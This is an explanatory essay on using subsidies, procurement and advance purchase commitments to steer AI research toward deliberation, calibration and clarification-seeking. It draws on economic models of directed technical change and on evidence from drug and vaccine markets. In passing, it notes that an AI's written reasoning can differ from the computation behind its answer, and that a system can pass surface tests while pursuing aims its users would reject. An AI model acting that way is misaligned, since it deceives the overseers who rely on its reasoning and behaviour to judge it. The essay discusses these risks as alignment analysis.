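# Using Market Demand to Redirect AI Research Toward Alignment-Relevant Properties

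## The proposal and the economic model behind it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their users and developers intend, and to keep people able to correct the systems when they don't. Most alignment researchers work on the systems directly, through training methods and tests. Some economists and AI safety researchers want to influence the market as well. AI companies research what they expect to be profitable, so if buyers and funders start paying for different things, the companies should change what they research. These proposals aim to direct research toward alignment-relevant properties, which are traits that might make an AI system easier to trust or correct. The main ones are deliberation (working through a problem before answering), calibration (stating confidence accurately) and clarification-seeking (asking when an instruction is unclear).

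Buyers and funders can steer research toward a property in three ways. Subsidies, such as grants and tax credits, make research on the property cheaper or more rewarding. Through procurement, a government or other large organisation can make the property a requirement for anything it buys. Buyers and funders can also choose which flagship applications to support, meaning prominent uses of AI whose needs shape what developers work on. A tool that summarises clinical trials for doctors needs honest statements of uncertainty far more than a companion chatbot does, so investors who back the clinical tool indirectly back research on calibration.

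### Where the idea comes from

The general aim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom reasoned that some people would probably get around a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but that people have some power over the order in which technologies arrive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) disputes the premise about commercial potential. Opponents of nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too costly to develop, so society partly decides a technology's commercial potential. Steering by demand relies on the same observation, except that buyers raise the commercial potential of something they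 want.

Nielsen's larger worry is that informed people can't agree on which technologies count as protective. A missile shield, for example, defends a country but also lets it strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom himself, in 2002, listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it might help with the risks of nanotechnology. Judging individual properties of a system is easier than judging whole technologies, but the difficulty remains, because people will hand more work to a system they have better reason to trust.

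Economists became interested in steering AI because they were concerned about jobs. In the draft handbook chapter *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, Klinova collects calls from Daron Acemoglu, Anton Korinek, Joseph Stiglitz and others for AI that complements workers instead of replacing them, and asks why so few governments have acted on them. One reason is that nobody can tell in advance which research will help workers. Jobs can appear or vanish at a company's suppliers and competitors as well as at the company itself. Early research also feeds many later applications, and the effect of a single application can depend on where it is used. Self-driving technology, for example, displaces drivers on ordinary roads but also lets people reach places too dangerous for a human driver. Meanwhile, AI companies have begun to describe their products as "augmenting" humans. They can say this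 whether or not it is true, so buyers learn nothing from it, and Klinova wants companies to back the claim with disclosed measurements.

Other writing on AI safety contains similar ideas. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann 2023), a research agenda for economists, lists steering AI development through subsidies and restrictions as an open problem. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, argues for federal support of research on AI reliability and security partly on commercial grounds, because only 32% of Americans trust AI and distrust slows adoption. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares alignment research to an industry that governments built up through subsidies and purchasing. A commenter objected that AI companies could capture subsidies meant for alignment. This is much the same problem as Klinova's complaint about claims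 that are easy to make, since buyers can only reward properties they can recognise.

### The three properties and how to measure them

Deliberation means working through a problem in explicit steps before answering or acting. When the steps are written out, a supervisor can check them before the system does anything irreversible, and the system has a chance to catch its own mistakes. This protection is partial, because the written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced the answer.

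Clarification-seeking means asking the user what they mean, instead of guessing, when an instruction is ambiguous. An assistant told to clean up a customer database might remove duplicate entries, or every customer who hasn't bought anything for a year. Many of the failures that alignment researchers worry about begin when a system competently pursues the wrong reading of what someone wanted, and the damage grows once the system acts without supervision. A fair test mixes ambiguous instructions with clear ones and counts needless questions as well as useful ones, so that a system can't get full marks by asking about everything.

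Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated system gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. This matters for alignment because people decide what to check and what to delegate partly by how sure the system sounds. Calibration has the most settled measurement of the three properties. Suppose a system answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%. It gets four of the first five right (80%) and two of the other five (40%), so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which researchers call the expected calibration error, is 15 points.

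Ten answers are far too few to judge a system's calibration. A perfectly calibrated system that answers five questions at 90% confidence would still get at least one wrong about 41% of the time, so evaluators use hundreds or thousands of questions. Calibration error also has a loophole, because a contract that pays for low calibration error alone can lead a buyer to pick the less useful system. A second system that also gets six of the ten right, but attaches 60% confidence to every answer, would have a calibration error of zero, even though users couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. The Brier score, which averages the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), partly closes this loophole. Lower is better, and the overconfident system scores 0.225 against 0.24 for the uninformative one.

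An evaluator can observe all of these behaviours from outside, which makes them convenient to buy but limits what the buyer gets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that its measurements of alignment still covered relatively surface-level properties, adequate for the chatbots of the time but not for future systems in high-stakes settings that nobody can anticipate. A system could deliberate, report its confidence accurately and ask good questions, and still pursue aims its users would reject.

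### From dear labour to market size

The proposal is based on the economic theory of directed technical change, in which profit incentives determine which kinds of technology get researched, as well as how much research is done. John Hicks introduced the idea in 1932, arguing that when an input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Expensive labour, for example, leads to labour-saving machines. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) traces the idea from Hicks to Charles Kennedy, who in 1964 tied the direction of invention to each input's share of total cost.

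The models of the 1960s did not include inventors who chose projects for profit. Economists assumed a rule for the direction of invention, and the results depended heavily on that rule. *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) restates those models with inventors who respond to profit. This adds a new force, because inventors earn more from a technology that many people can use. An abundant input can therefore attract research because it is abundant, which is close to the opposite of what Hicks expected.

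*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) compares the two forces. Under the price effect, research moves toward technologies whose products are scarce and so sell at a higher price. Under the market size effect, it moves toward technologies that can be sold more widely. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input or product replaces another. They are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements, each worth little without the other, when σ is below 1. The theory's best-known application is to education. The supply of college graduates in rich countries rose for decades while technology increasingly favoured graduates.

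An older episode shows the mechanism more clearly. During the American Civil War, the Union blockade of the South cut British mills off from American cotton. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines couldn't handle. Walker Hanlon, in a study that Acemoglu later reviewed, found that British patents for spinning machinery rose sharply, while patents for weaving and for technology outside textiles did not. Inventors were responding to a larger market for machines that could spin Indian cotton.

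### Two goods and a fixed number of scientists

The most useful version of the theory here is in *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023), which simplifies it to two goods. Acemoglu's examples come from automation, health care and energy. In this illustration, good 1 is raw AI capability and good 2 is reliability, and we assume for now that a customer could buy them separately.

Producers make each good with machines and a specialised factor, such as workers trained for that line of production. Scientists invent new kinds of machine and earn the profits on the ones they invent. The number of scientists is fixed and each works in whichever field pays better, so one field can gain scientists only if the other loses them. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous warn that this assumption isn't innocuous. It fits AI badly, since new money can bring new researchers into the field. The profit on a machine rises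 with the price of the good it helps to make and with the amount of the specialised factor available to work with it. Path dependence, written δ, is the degree to which past advances in a field make further advances in that field easier. At δ = 0, a technological lead doesn't make the next invention easier.

Scientists work in both fields only if both pay the same. Suppose reliability technology gains a 1% lead. The market now has more reliability in it, its price falls, and the relative profit on reliability machines drops by 1/σ percent. The lead also makes the next invention in reliability easier, by δ percent. If the price drop outweighs the easier research, scientists drift back toward capability, and the two fields settle at a stable ratio. In simplified form the ratio is

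n = K × D^(1/(1−δσ)) × L^((σ−1)/(1−δσ))

Here n is the level of reliability technology relative to capability technology. D is the relative quantity of reliability that buyers would choose if both goods cost the same, so it stands for taste, or for a purchasing rule. L is the relative supply of the factor that works with reliability technology. K gathers up everything else, including how hard research is in each field and how far sellers can mark up their prices. (Acemoglu writes the demand term with a weight γ, whose exponent is ε/(1−δσ), where ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods. D is γ raised to the power ε.)

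D and L are easy to confuse because both are changes in demand for the technology, but they behave differently. D rises when buyers place more weight on reliability, for example when a government starts buying only well-calibrated systems. This raises the price of reliability and the profit from improving it, with no opposing effect at first. In the stable case, the exponent on D is at least 1 whatever the value of σ.

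A larger supply of the matching factor has a more ambiguous effect. Suppose a training programme doubles the number of analysts who know how to work with probability estimates. More people can now use reliability technology, which benefits its sellers. But those people also produce more of the good, which lowers its price. A 1% rise in L adds 1% to relative profit through market size and subtracts 1/σ percent through price. Research therefore shifts toward reliability technology if σ is above 1, because the market size effect is larger, and away from it if σ is below 1.

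A research subsidy works through K because it multiplies what a scientist earns in the chosen field. A flagship application probably works through both D and K. Acemoglu suggests that shared visions and the pursuit of reputation have pushed AI researchers toward matching human performance, and he treats such beliefs as mistakes about how productive each line of research is. A successful product that does something other than match human performance might correct these mistakes, though the model leaves out where the beliefs come from.

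### What the estimates look like

To estimate σ and δ, Acemoglu refitted the relationship to data from earlier studies. The automation data cover patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. Acemoglu compared each country's flow of automation patents, relative to other patents, with how fast its workforce was expected to age, because an ageing workforce leaves fewer people for manual jobs and so enlarges the market for machines.

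The disease data cover medical articles on 279 diseases in 193 countries between 1990 and 2019. Acemoglu compared the flow of articles on each disease in each country with the healthy years of life people there lost to the disease.

The table gives results for five-year and ten-year periods. The last two columns show the long-run percentage change in the technology ratio after a 1% rise in L or D.

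| Data | σ | δ | δσ | Response to L | Response to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, five-year | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Automation, ten-year | 1.85 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Disease research, five-year | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Disease research, ten-year | 1.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.0 |

For automation, σ is 1.69, so a 1% rise in L raises relative profit by 1 − 0.59 = 0.41%. Each 1% rise in the technology ratio then lowers relative profit by 0.59% through the price effect and raises it by 0.23% by making research easier, a net loss of 0.36%. The ratio must therefore rise by 0.41/0.36, or about 1.1%, before the two fields are equally profitable again. For disease research, σ is barely above 1, so the market size and price effects nearly cancel, and a 1% heavier disease burden brings only about 0.11% more research.

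That tenfold difference between the two settings is a reason not to apply either number to AI. The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error on δ for automation is 0.14, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.5.

The disease figure has a further problem. Acemoglu treats both ageing and disease burden as changes in market size and matches both to the exponent on L. That seems natural for ageing, which changes the supply of workers. But a disease burden looks more like a change in what patients want, which is D, and D has an exponent of at least 1 in the model. If a 1% heavier burden meant 1% more paying demand, research should have responded about ten times as strongly as it did. The gap may arise because need often doesn't become paying demand. Acemoglu cites work with colleagues showing that medical research responds to the disease burden of rich countries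 but not to that of poor ones. Real scientists may also change fields less readily than those in the model. The drug and vaccine studies are better evidence of how research responds to demand, because they look more directly at changes in what buyers will pay for.

Acemoglu's case for changing the ratio that the market produces rests on harms and benefits that prices leave out, and the same two parameters magnify them. In the automation case, Acemoglu puts the unpriced harm to workers at 7%, and the socially best ratio of automation to other technology is 18% below the market's. The welfare loss is smaller, about 1% of consumption. Officials need only measure the harm here, not predict which technologies will succeed. An alignment subsidy would need a similar figure for what calibration or clarification-seeking is worth to people other than the buyer. Without one, the model can support the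 direction of a subsidy but gives little guidance on its size.

### When a temporary push lasts

Governments change and grants run out, so it matters whether research stays redirected after a policy ends. In this model, that depends on whether δσ is below or above 1.

Below 1, the fall in price after a technological lead outweighs the lead's benefit to further research. A five-year programme can then raise reliability technology relative to capability technology, but when it ends, the ratio between them is higher than the market supports, and reliability research is less profitable than capability research. In the dynamic version of Acemoglu's model, every scientist then moves to capability research and stays there until the old ratio returns, though the inventions made during the programme survive.

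When δσ is above 1, path dependence is the stronger force, and scientists move into whichever field is ahead until only that field advances. A large enough temporary push can then shift research into a new field permanently, while a smaller push has no lasting effect. Every row in the table has a δσ well below 1. So do the estimates from car patents, where Acemoglu finds a σ of 2.7 and a δσ of about 0.5.

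This seems to conflict with *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), a well-known earlier paper that models clean and dirty energy and finds that a temporary subsidy can redirect research permanently. In the model, dirty technology starts out ahead, and without policy every scientist works on it. A long enough subsidy to clean research closes the gap. Once clean technology is sufficiently advanced, it pays better on its own, so the government can end the subsidy and scientists will keep working on it. Delay widens the gap, so the subsidy must then run for longer.

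The two papers are consistent, given their different assumptions about knowledge. In the 2012 model, advances in dirty technology contribute nothing to clean technology, and vice versa, which corresponds to δ = 1. The tipping condition then reduces to σ > 1, so any pair of substitutes can tip. In the 2023 model, knowledge flows between fields, so δ is lower and tipping requires much closer substitutes. How much research in one field helps the other is therefore as important as how readily customers substitute between their products. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2023) similarly finds that, across a whole network of technologies, substitution and knowledge spillovers together determine the size and speed of the redirection that follows a policy.

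The threshold also depends on whether workers can move between sectors. Acemoglu assumes they cannot, whereas Dechezleprêtre and Hémous let them move toward the more advanced sector, which enlarges the market there and lowers the condition for tipping to σ > 2 − δ. This lower threshold may be more relevant to AI, because computing hardware and software engineers move between uses quite easily. The five-year automation estimates fall just below it (1.69 against 1.77) and the ten-year estimates just above it (1.85 against 1.76). These estimates are too close to the threshold to justify confidence about which side a given pair of technologies is on.

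Even if research is successfully redirected, the original problem can keep growing. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when clean and dirty energy are only weak substitutes, all research can move to clean technology while dirty production continues to rise, because demand for both grows as the economy gets richer. They also find that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. As Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain, an inventor in a young field receives little of the value that later inventors will build on the first invention, and a tax that changes only current sales doesn't correct this. AI procurement also acts on current sales, so it might likewise need to be combined with research grants.

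### Capability and reliability as complements

Capability and reliability may be complements, whereas the analysis so far has treated the two goods as substitutes, like wind and coal. A system that can draft a legal contract but invents one clause in twenty is of limited use to a law firm, and each gain in drafting skill makes the missing reliability more valuable. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two goods, is below 1, the policy conclusions change.

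Acemoglu and colleagues work through this case briefly. Scientists go to the lagging field, because its product is scarce and its price is high. Once it catches up, they split between the two fields so that both technologies grow at the same rate. This requires more scientists in the harder field. If an attempt in reliability succeeds half as often as one in capability, two-thirds of the scientists end up in reliability. This happens without any policy, and a temporary subsidy does not affect the long-run split. A lasting change in demand still does, because the exponent on D remains positive.

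Jacob Moscona found that after the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest in the 1930s, agricultural research shifted toward the crops that had suffered most. Acemoglu interprets this as the price effect outweighing the market size effect, since a stronger market size effect would have led inventors to abandon the damaged crops. Energy-saving technology seems to follow the same logic. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a model of the US economy by John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson in which energy and other inputs are poor substitutes in the short run. Research on saving energy took off with the oil shocks of the 1970s, and in the model the market does not systematically misallocate research.

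The comparison with clean energy is awkward for advocates of alignment subsidies. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* argues that alignment research is probably key to staying competitive. Clean energy needed help because it was a substitute for something cheaper and further developed. A property that makes the main product more competitive is closer to energy saving, and developers have their own reasons to work on it.

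The complements argument works only if buyers notice unreliability and pay more to avoid it. A law firm will eventually find the invented clause, but a person who asks a chatbot for medical advice may never learn that the answer was less certain than it sounded, and third parties harmed by an error aren't buyers at all. Where most cases are like these, the price of reliability stays low however scarce it is. The argument also implies only that the lagging field catches up eventually, not that it does so before someone puts a highly capable but unreliable system to serious use.

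### Traits of a single system

The model fits AI worst where it treats reliability and capability as separate goods. A driver can choose between an electric car and a petrol one, and an economist can count the patents behind each. AI customers instead pay one price for access to a general system that bundles some level of capability, calibration and tendency to ask questions. Calibration therefore has no separate price for a price effect to act on, and no sales figures from which to estimate σ. A developer who improves calibration gets paid for it only if the whole system sells better or keeps a customer who would otherwise have left.

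The closest model in the literature is an extension that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous call grey innovation. In it, scientists can improve either the dirty product's fuel efficiency or its other traits, such as the speed of a car. The two are complements, so scientists move to whichever lags, and research stays balanced between them. The choice between the dirty product and its clean rival, however, remains prone to lock-in. If a general AI system resembles the dirty product in this respect, ordinary competition would keep developers from neglecting reliability entirely but would not move them to a fundamentally safer design.

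Grey innovation can also increase the harm it is meant to reduce. A more fuel-efficient engine burns less fuel per mile but makes petrol cars more attractive, so total emissions can rise or fall depending on how advanced each technology already is. Better calibration could work the same way, by lowering the rate of misplaced trust per answer while giving people reason to use the system for more tasks and riskier ones.

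Shared research also makes the model harder to apply. The same training run can improve a system's problem-solving and its habit of reasoning in steps, so work that a developer classes as capability research may also improve deliberation. In the model, this means large spillovers and a low δ, which favours the stable case, where the effects of temporary pushes fade and only lasting demand sustains a shift in research. Shared research also makes the effect of any purchase hard to trace. A developer facing a new calibration requirement might redirect its researchers, or it might meet the requirement with a superficial adjustment to the finished system and leave its research programme unchanged.

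## What larger markets did to research on drugs and vaccines

Medicine is the industry where economists have best measured how demand directs research. Drug companies choose which diseases to work on, sales data show what each kind of drug earns, and regulators record every new product. The main difficulty is telling cause from effect. A good new drug creates its own sales, so revenue and new drugs would rise together even if companies ignored demand when planning research. Economists have therefore looked for changes in demand unrelated to scientific progress.

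### An ageing population

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found such a change in the ageing of the US population. The baby boomers were mostly under 30 in the 1970s and between 30 and 60 in the 1980s and 1990s. As they aged, the market for drugs that young people use shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people use. Birth rates decades earlier had caused this shift, so laboratory discoveries couldn't have caused it.

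Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys from 1996 to 1998 to estimate the share of its income each age group spent on each category. They held these shares fixed and multiplied them by each group's total income in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000. Suppose people under 30 spend 0.3% of their income on antibiotics and everyone else spends 0.1%. If the under-30s' share of national income falls from 40% to 30%, the potential market for antibiotics falls from 0.18% of national income to 0.16%, a drop of 11%. A much better antibiotic would raise actual sales but would not change this measure, because the spending shares are fixed.

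They then compared potential markets with the drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, approved in each category. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, approvals of new non-generic drugs rose by 3.82% (standard error 1.15). The response was similar for the 442 drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market. Controlling for deaths from each disease, federal research funding and earlier trends in approvals barely changed the result. But the main estimate gives more weight to categories with higher spending. The estimate for non-generic drugs falls to 1.8% without this weighting and to 1.7% without antibiotics, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

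Companies also seem to have planned ahead. Approvals of drugs with new ingredients tracked the size of the market five years later somewhat more closely than its current size. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to approval, companies were probably responding to demand they expected 10 to 20 years ahead. Changes in demand caused by ageing are unusually easy to forecast, because everyone who will be 60 in twenty years is already 40. An AI developer deciding whether to invest in calibration has no comparable forecast of what governments will require from their suppliers.

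The estimate describes which drugs companies develop, but provides little evidence about how much research they do in total. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for trends common to all categories, the response fell from 3.8 to 0.22, although they warn that other changes over the period account for part of the drop. Advocates of steering AI mostly want to change which research gets done, so this limitation is acceptable for their purposes.

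### From 4% to 0.23%

Using a separate survey of doctors, Acemoglu and Linn found that actual drug use in a category rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in its potential market. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in proportion to the actual market, which explains why a 1% change in the potential market could produce a response as large as 4%. The conversion from potential to actual market is less secure than the rest of the study because, as Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge, some of the increase in use may have come from the new drugs themselves, a feedback their design was meant to exclude.

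In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) measured revenue directly and found a much weaker response. They used drug sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to estimate the lifetime revenue of the drugs patented in each disease class in each four-year period. To separate demand from the drugs' effect on their own sales, they used only the variation in revenue predicted by population, national income and deaths from disease. On average across disease classes, a 1% increase in expected revenue was associated with 0.23% more drugs based on a new chemical compound. When they assumed the same response in every class, the estimate was 0.10%, and estimates across all their methods ranged from 0.03% to 0.32%.

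An elasticity of 0.23 means that a market has to grow by about four times the revenue of an average drug to attract one more. Dubois and colleagues estimate that it takes $2.5 billion in lifetime revenue, or about $200 million a year for 20 years, to attract one additional drug. This is plausible given what companies spend. Estimates at the time put the cost of developing a drug, including failures, at $800 million to $1 billion. Production and marketing took roughly half of revenue, so a company would need $1.6 to $2 billion in sales to break even.

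Dubois and colleagues suggest that research grows more slowly than revenue because companies take up the easiest ideas first, rival teams duplicate each other's work, and larger markets lead companies to take on larger and more expensive projects. Competition also lowers prices, so the number of drugs grows more slowly than the number of patients. In their simplest model, where every drug costs the same to develop, the number of drugs grows with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients attract only twice as many drugs. But lower prices already show up as lower revenue, so they can't explain the 0.23. For the number of drugs to grow more slowly than revenue in that model, each additional drug must cost more to develop than the last.

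The two studies' estimates are closer than they look. Dubois and colleagues compare their 0.23 with Acemoglu and Linn's 4 and object that such a large response would require innovation to get cheaper as companies do more of it. But the 4 refers to potential markets. The figure for actual markets is about 1, so the gap is roughly fourfold rather than seventeenfold. The studies also count different kinds of drug, but that doesn't explain the remaining gap, because Acemoglu and Linn got nearly the same answer when they counted only new active ingredients. Geography might explain some of it, since profit margins are higher in the United States than in most of the other 13 countries, and a dollar of American revenue may therefore attract more research. Dubois and colleagues concede that they can't tell how much each difference in method contributes.

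Other studies that they review give both higher and lower estimates. Several find that a 1% rise in prices or patient numbers brings 0.5% to 0.6% more research spending, drugs in development or new treatments. When the US government began subsidising prescription drugs for the elderly through Medicare, its public insurance programme, early-stage clinical trials rose by 2.8% for each 1% increase in market size. Trials may respond more strongly than finished drugs because companies add less promising candidates as they expand. For the same reason, counting research papers or new projects could overestimate the effect of an AI purchasing rule.

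The two-good model of directed technical change implies that research should respond at least in proportion to demand. Acemoglu and Linn's result roughly fits that prediction. The 0.23 estimate falls well short of it, though it is still about twice the 0.11 that Acemoglu found for disease burden. For AI, 0.23 is probably the safer starting point, because it is based on revenue that companies could expect to collect and because AI companies are likely to make the cheap improvements to a property like calibration first. But the estimate comes from markets where each disease has its own sales, whereas AI companies don't sell calibration separately.

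### Which stage of research responds

Acemoglu and Linn also looked at patents, which companies file years before a drug reaches patients. They found no significant link between patents and the size of the US market. They did find a link when they measured market size using the combined population of rich countries, and they describe the weak patent results as a puzzle. Demand may have less influence on early research than on the later work of turning a discovery into a product.

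*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein 2004) provides a clearer test, using three changes in US vaccine policy. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund that protected manufacturers from lawsuits over childhood vaccines against polio, diphtheria, tetanus, measles, mumps, rubella and whooping cough. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended vaccinating every infant against hepatitis B. Until then, only high-risk groups had been advised to get the vaccine. In 1993 Medicare began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination for its members. Officials wanted more people to receive existing vaccines, but each policy also made it more profitable to develop new vaccines against the same diseases, either by enlarging the market or by cutting legal costs.

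Finkelstein compared these diseases with 26 others that the policies didn't affect, using data on vaccine trials from 1983 to 1999. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 human trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards, they started about 1.2 more a year than the trend in the other diseases would predict, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted to the end of the data. After seven years, regulators were approving 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year per disease.

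The response was modest in dollar terms. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected annual revenue by $518 million and $98 million, an average of $308 million. The additional 1.2 trials cost about $19 million a year, so research spending rose by about 6 cents for each extra dollar of expected annual revenue.

Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal trials or patent applications, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. An earlier draft, *Health Policy and Technological Change* (2003), describes the response as the commercialisation of existing technology. The speed of the response supports this, since no company can invent a vaccine in a year. Many companies already had candidates they had shelved after animal testing because the market looked too small. In the first three years, almost all the new trials came from companies that already sold vaccines, which were the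 most likely to have such candidates.

The evidence on early research is weaker than the evidence on clinical trials. The data on animal trials are less complete, and companies and universities patent only a small part of basic vaccine research. The estimates are also imprecise. The result for animal trials is compatible with both no change and an increase of about 0.45 trials a year, which would roughly equal the average across all the diseases. Finkelstein suggests that uncertainty about future policy may discourage early research, since a company starting from scratch has to guess what the government will pay for in fifteen years. Larger or differently designed incentives might still increase early research.

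If AI developers behave similarly, a buyer who demands better calibration will mostly get methods that researchers already know about but no developer has thought worth building into a product. That could be valuable, especially if many such methods exist. The buyer's demand would do less to answer basic questions, such as why models are miscalibrated. The delay should matter less in AI, because developers release new models several times a year, whereas a new vaccine takes seven or eight years to get from its first human trial to approval. But anyone working on an alignment problem that needs a decade of basic research would face the same uncertainty about future buyers.

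The policies also show that extra research can be worth very little. The hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95% effective and soon reached 90% of children, so Finkelstein counts the $20 million a year of new research on it as waste, with companies competing for each other's customers. Flu vaccines had more room to improve, since the best one was 58% effective. In 2003 regulators approved a nasal flu vaccine that was 85% effective in healthy adults. Finkelstein credits the 1993 policy with this vaccine and values the improvement at $4.3 billion a year or more. That figure assumes that regulators would also approve the vaccine for the elderly, the group whose demand the policy had increased, which they had not yet done. An AI buyer would likewise gain most by paying for properties that current systems lack.

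### Long trials and short patents

Demand also rewards some results sooner than others. A US patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. Every year of testing therefore uses up a year of protection from competitors. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied how this affects cancer research. Companies normally have to show that a cancer drug extends survival, so trials take longer when the patients were likely to live for years anyway.

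Budish and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body, followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A patent filed on the day each trial began would have left 17 years of protected sales after the first trial and 2 after the second. A company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

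The same pattern appears across all cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011:

| Patients or purpose | Approximate five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | very poor | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | not applicable | 523 |

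Adjusting for the years of life lost at each stage, a rough measure of market size, hardly changes the pattern. The pattern might exist because scientists had fewer good ideas for treating early cancer, or because companies earn more from late treatments. Acemoglu argues that drugs that cure have higher profit margins than drugs that prevent, citing a melanoma drug that sold for $120,000 per course and extended life by about four months.

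To test whether trial length itself matters, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept evidence other than survival. Companies can finish these trials quickly even if patients live a long time, and the bias against patients with good survival prospects disappears. The bias is also weaker in publicly funded trials than in private ones. All six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied either on a faster measure than survival or on publicly funded trials. From these comparisons, Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials.

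They can't say how much of the distortion comes from patents and how much from companies being too impatient. The distinction matters for AI because AI developers depend less on patents than drug companies do. Impatience would carry over to AI, and so would the effect of a short sales period, because an AI model may have only months on the market before its developer replaces it.

A developer can test a model's calibration on thousands of questions in a day and show a buyer the result. Showing that a system stays honest and correctable while it manages a company's accounts for a year takes at least a year, and by then the developer may have retired the model. Buyers who pay for demonstrated results will therefore tend to get better calibration before reliable long-term behaviour, even if they care more about long-term behaviour.

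Budish and colleagues consider three remedies. Regulators could accept faster measures of success, and governments could start the period of protection when a product goes on sale or offer larger subsidies for projects that take longer. A faster measure helps only if it predicts the outcome that matters, and a good calibration score may not predict that a system is trustworthy in other ways. Subsidies for slow research avoid that problem, but someone has to choose which projects to fund.

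### Promising to buy a vaccine in advance

Demand for drugs and vaccines against diseases that mainly affect poor countries is too small to attract much research. The economist Michael Kremer argued that donors could create demand through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a future product at a set price if it meets a specification. A later government can't easily withdraw the promise, so it also reduces the uncertainty that Finkelstein describes. Donors pay nothing if companies fail, whereas they pay for a research grant even if it doesn't produce a vaccine.

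The largest test of the idea concerned pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many young children. In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme began in 2009. To qualify, a vaccine had to cover the strains responsible for at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region. Companies with a qualifying vaccine could sign ten-year supply contracts. They would receive $7 a dose at first, half of it from the donors' fund, and no more than $3.50 a dose once their share of the fund ran out.

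Each company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 20 million a year was entitled to a tenth of the fund, or $150 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money would last for about 43 million doses. The company then had to supply the other 157 million doses in its contract at the lower price. This rewarded companies for building factories large enough to serve poor countries. They might otherwise have hesitated to build them, for fear that buyers would then bargain the price down.

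GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a cheaper vaccine. In a 2020 review, Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Those figures are totals for the programme, so they don't measure its additionality, which is the part of a change that would not have happened without the intervention.

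The donors' pledge probably had almost no effect on whether the first two vaccines were invented. Pfizer's extended a vaccine already on sale in rich countries, and both companies' vaccines were in late development when the donors made their pledge. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the scheme paid large companies for products they had developed for wealthier customers. Kremer and colleagues reply that the donors deliberately chose a vaccine close to completion, whose main obstacle was factory capacity. They also point out that poor countries caught up with the rest of the world several years faster in using pneumococcal vaccine than in using rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines differed in other ways, including problems with supply.

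The commitment is more likely to have encouraged research on the Indian vaccine, because its developer was aiming at the market the donors had created. But the Gates Foundation had also given grants for its development, so nobody can say how much the promised sales contributed.

Some people have proposed a similar commitment for AI, but it could not rely on the benefit that is easiest to defend in the vaccine case, which is getting factories built. Once a developer has trained a better-calibrated model, it can serve more customers by renting computers. The commitment would therefore have to justify its cost by causing new research, and its sponsors would have to write the specification before anyone had built the product. Vaccine donors could name the strains they wanted covered because scientists already knew which ones were killing children. AI buyers could similarly set a target for calibration,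 but they don't yet have an agreed test for whether a system will remain correctable as it becomes more capable.

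## How fuel prices and army contracts changed the properties of products

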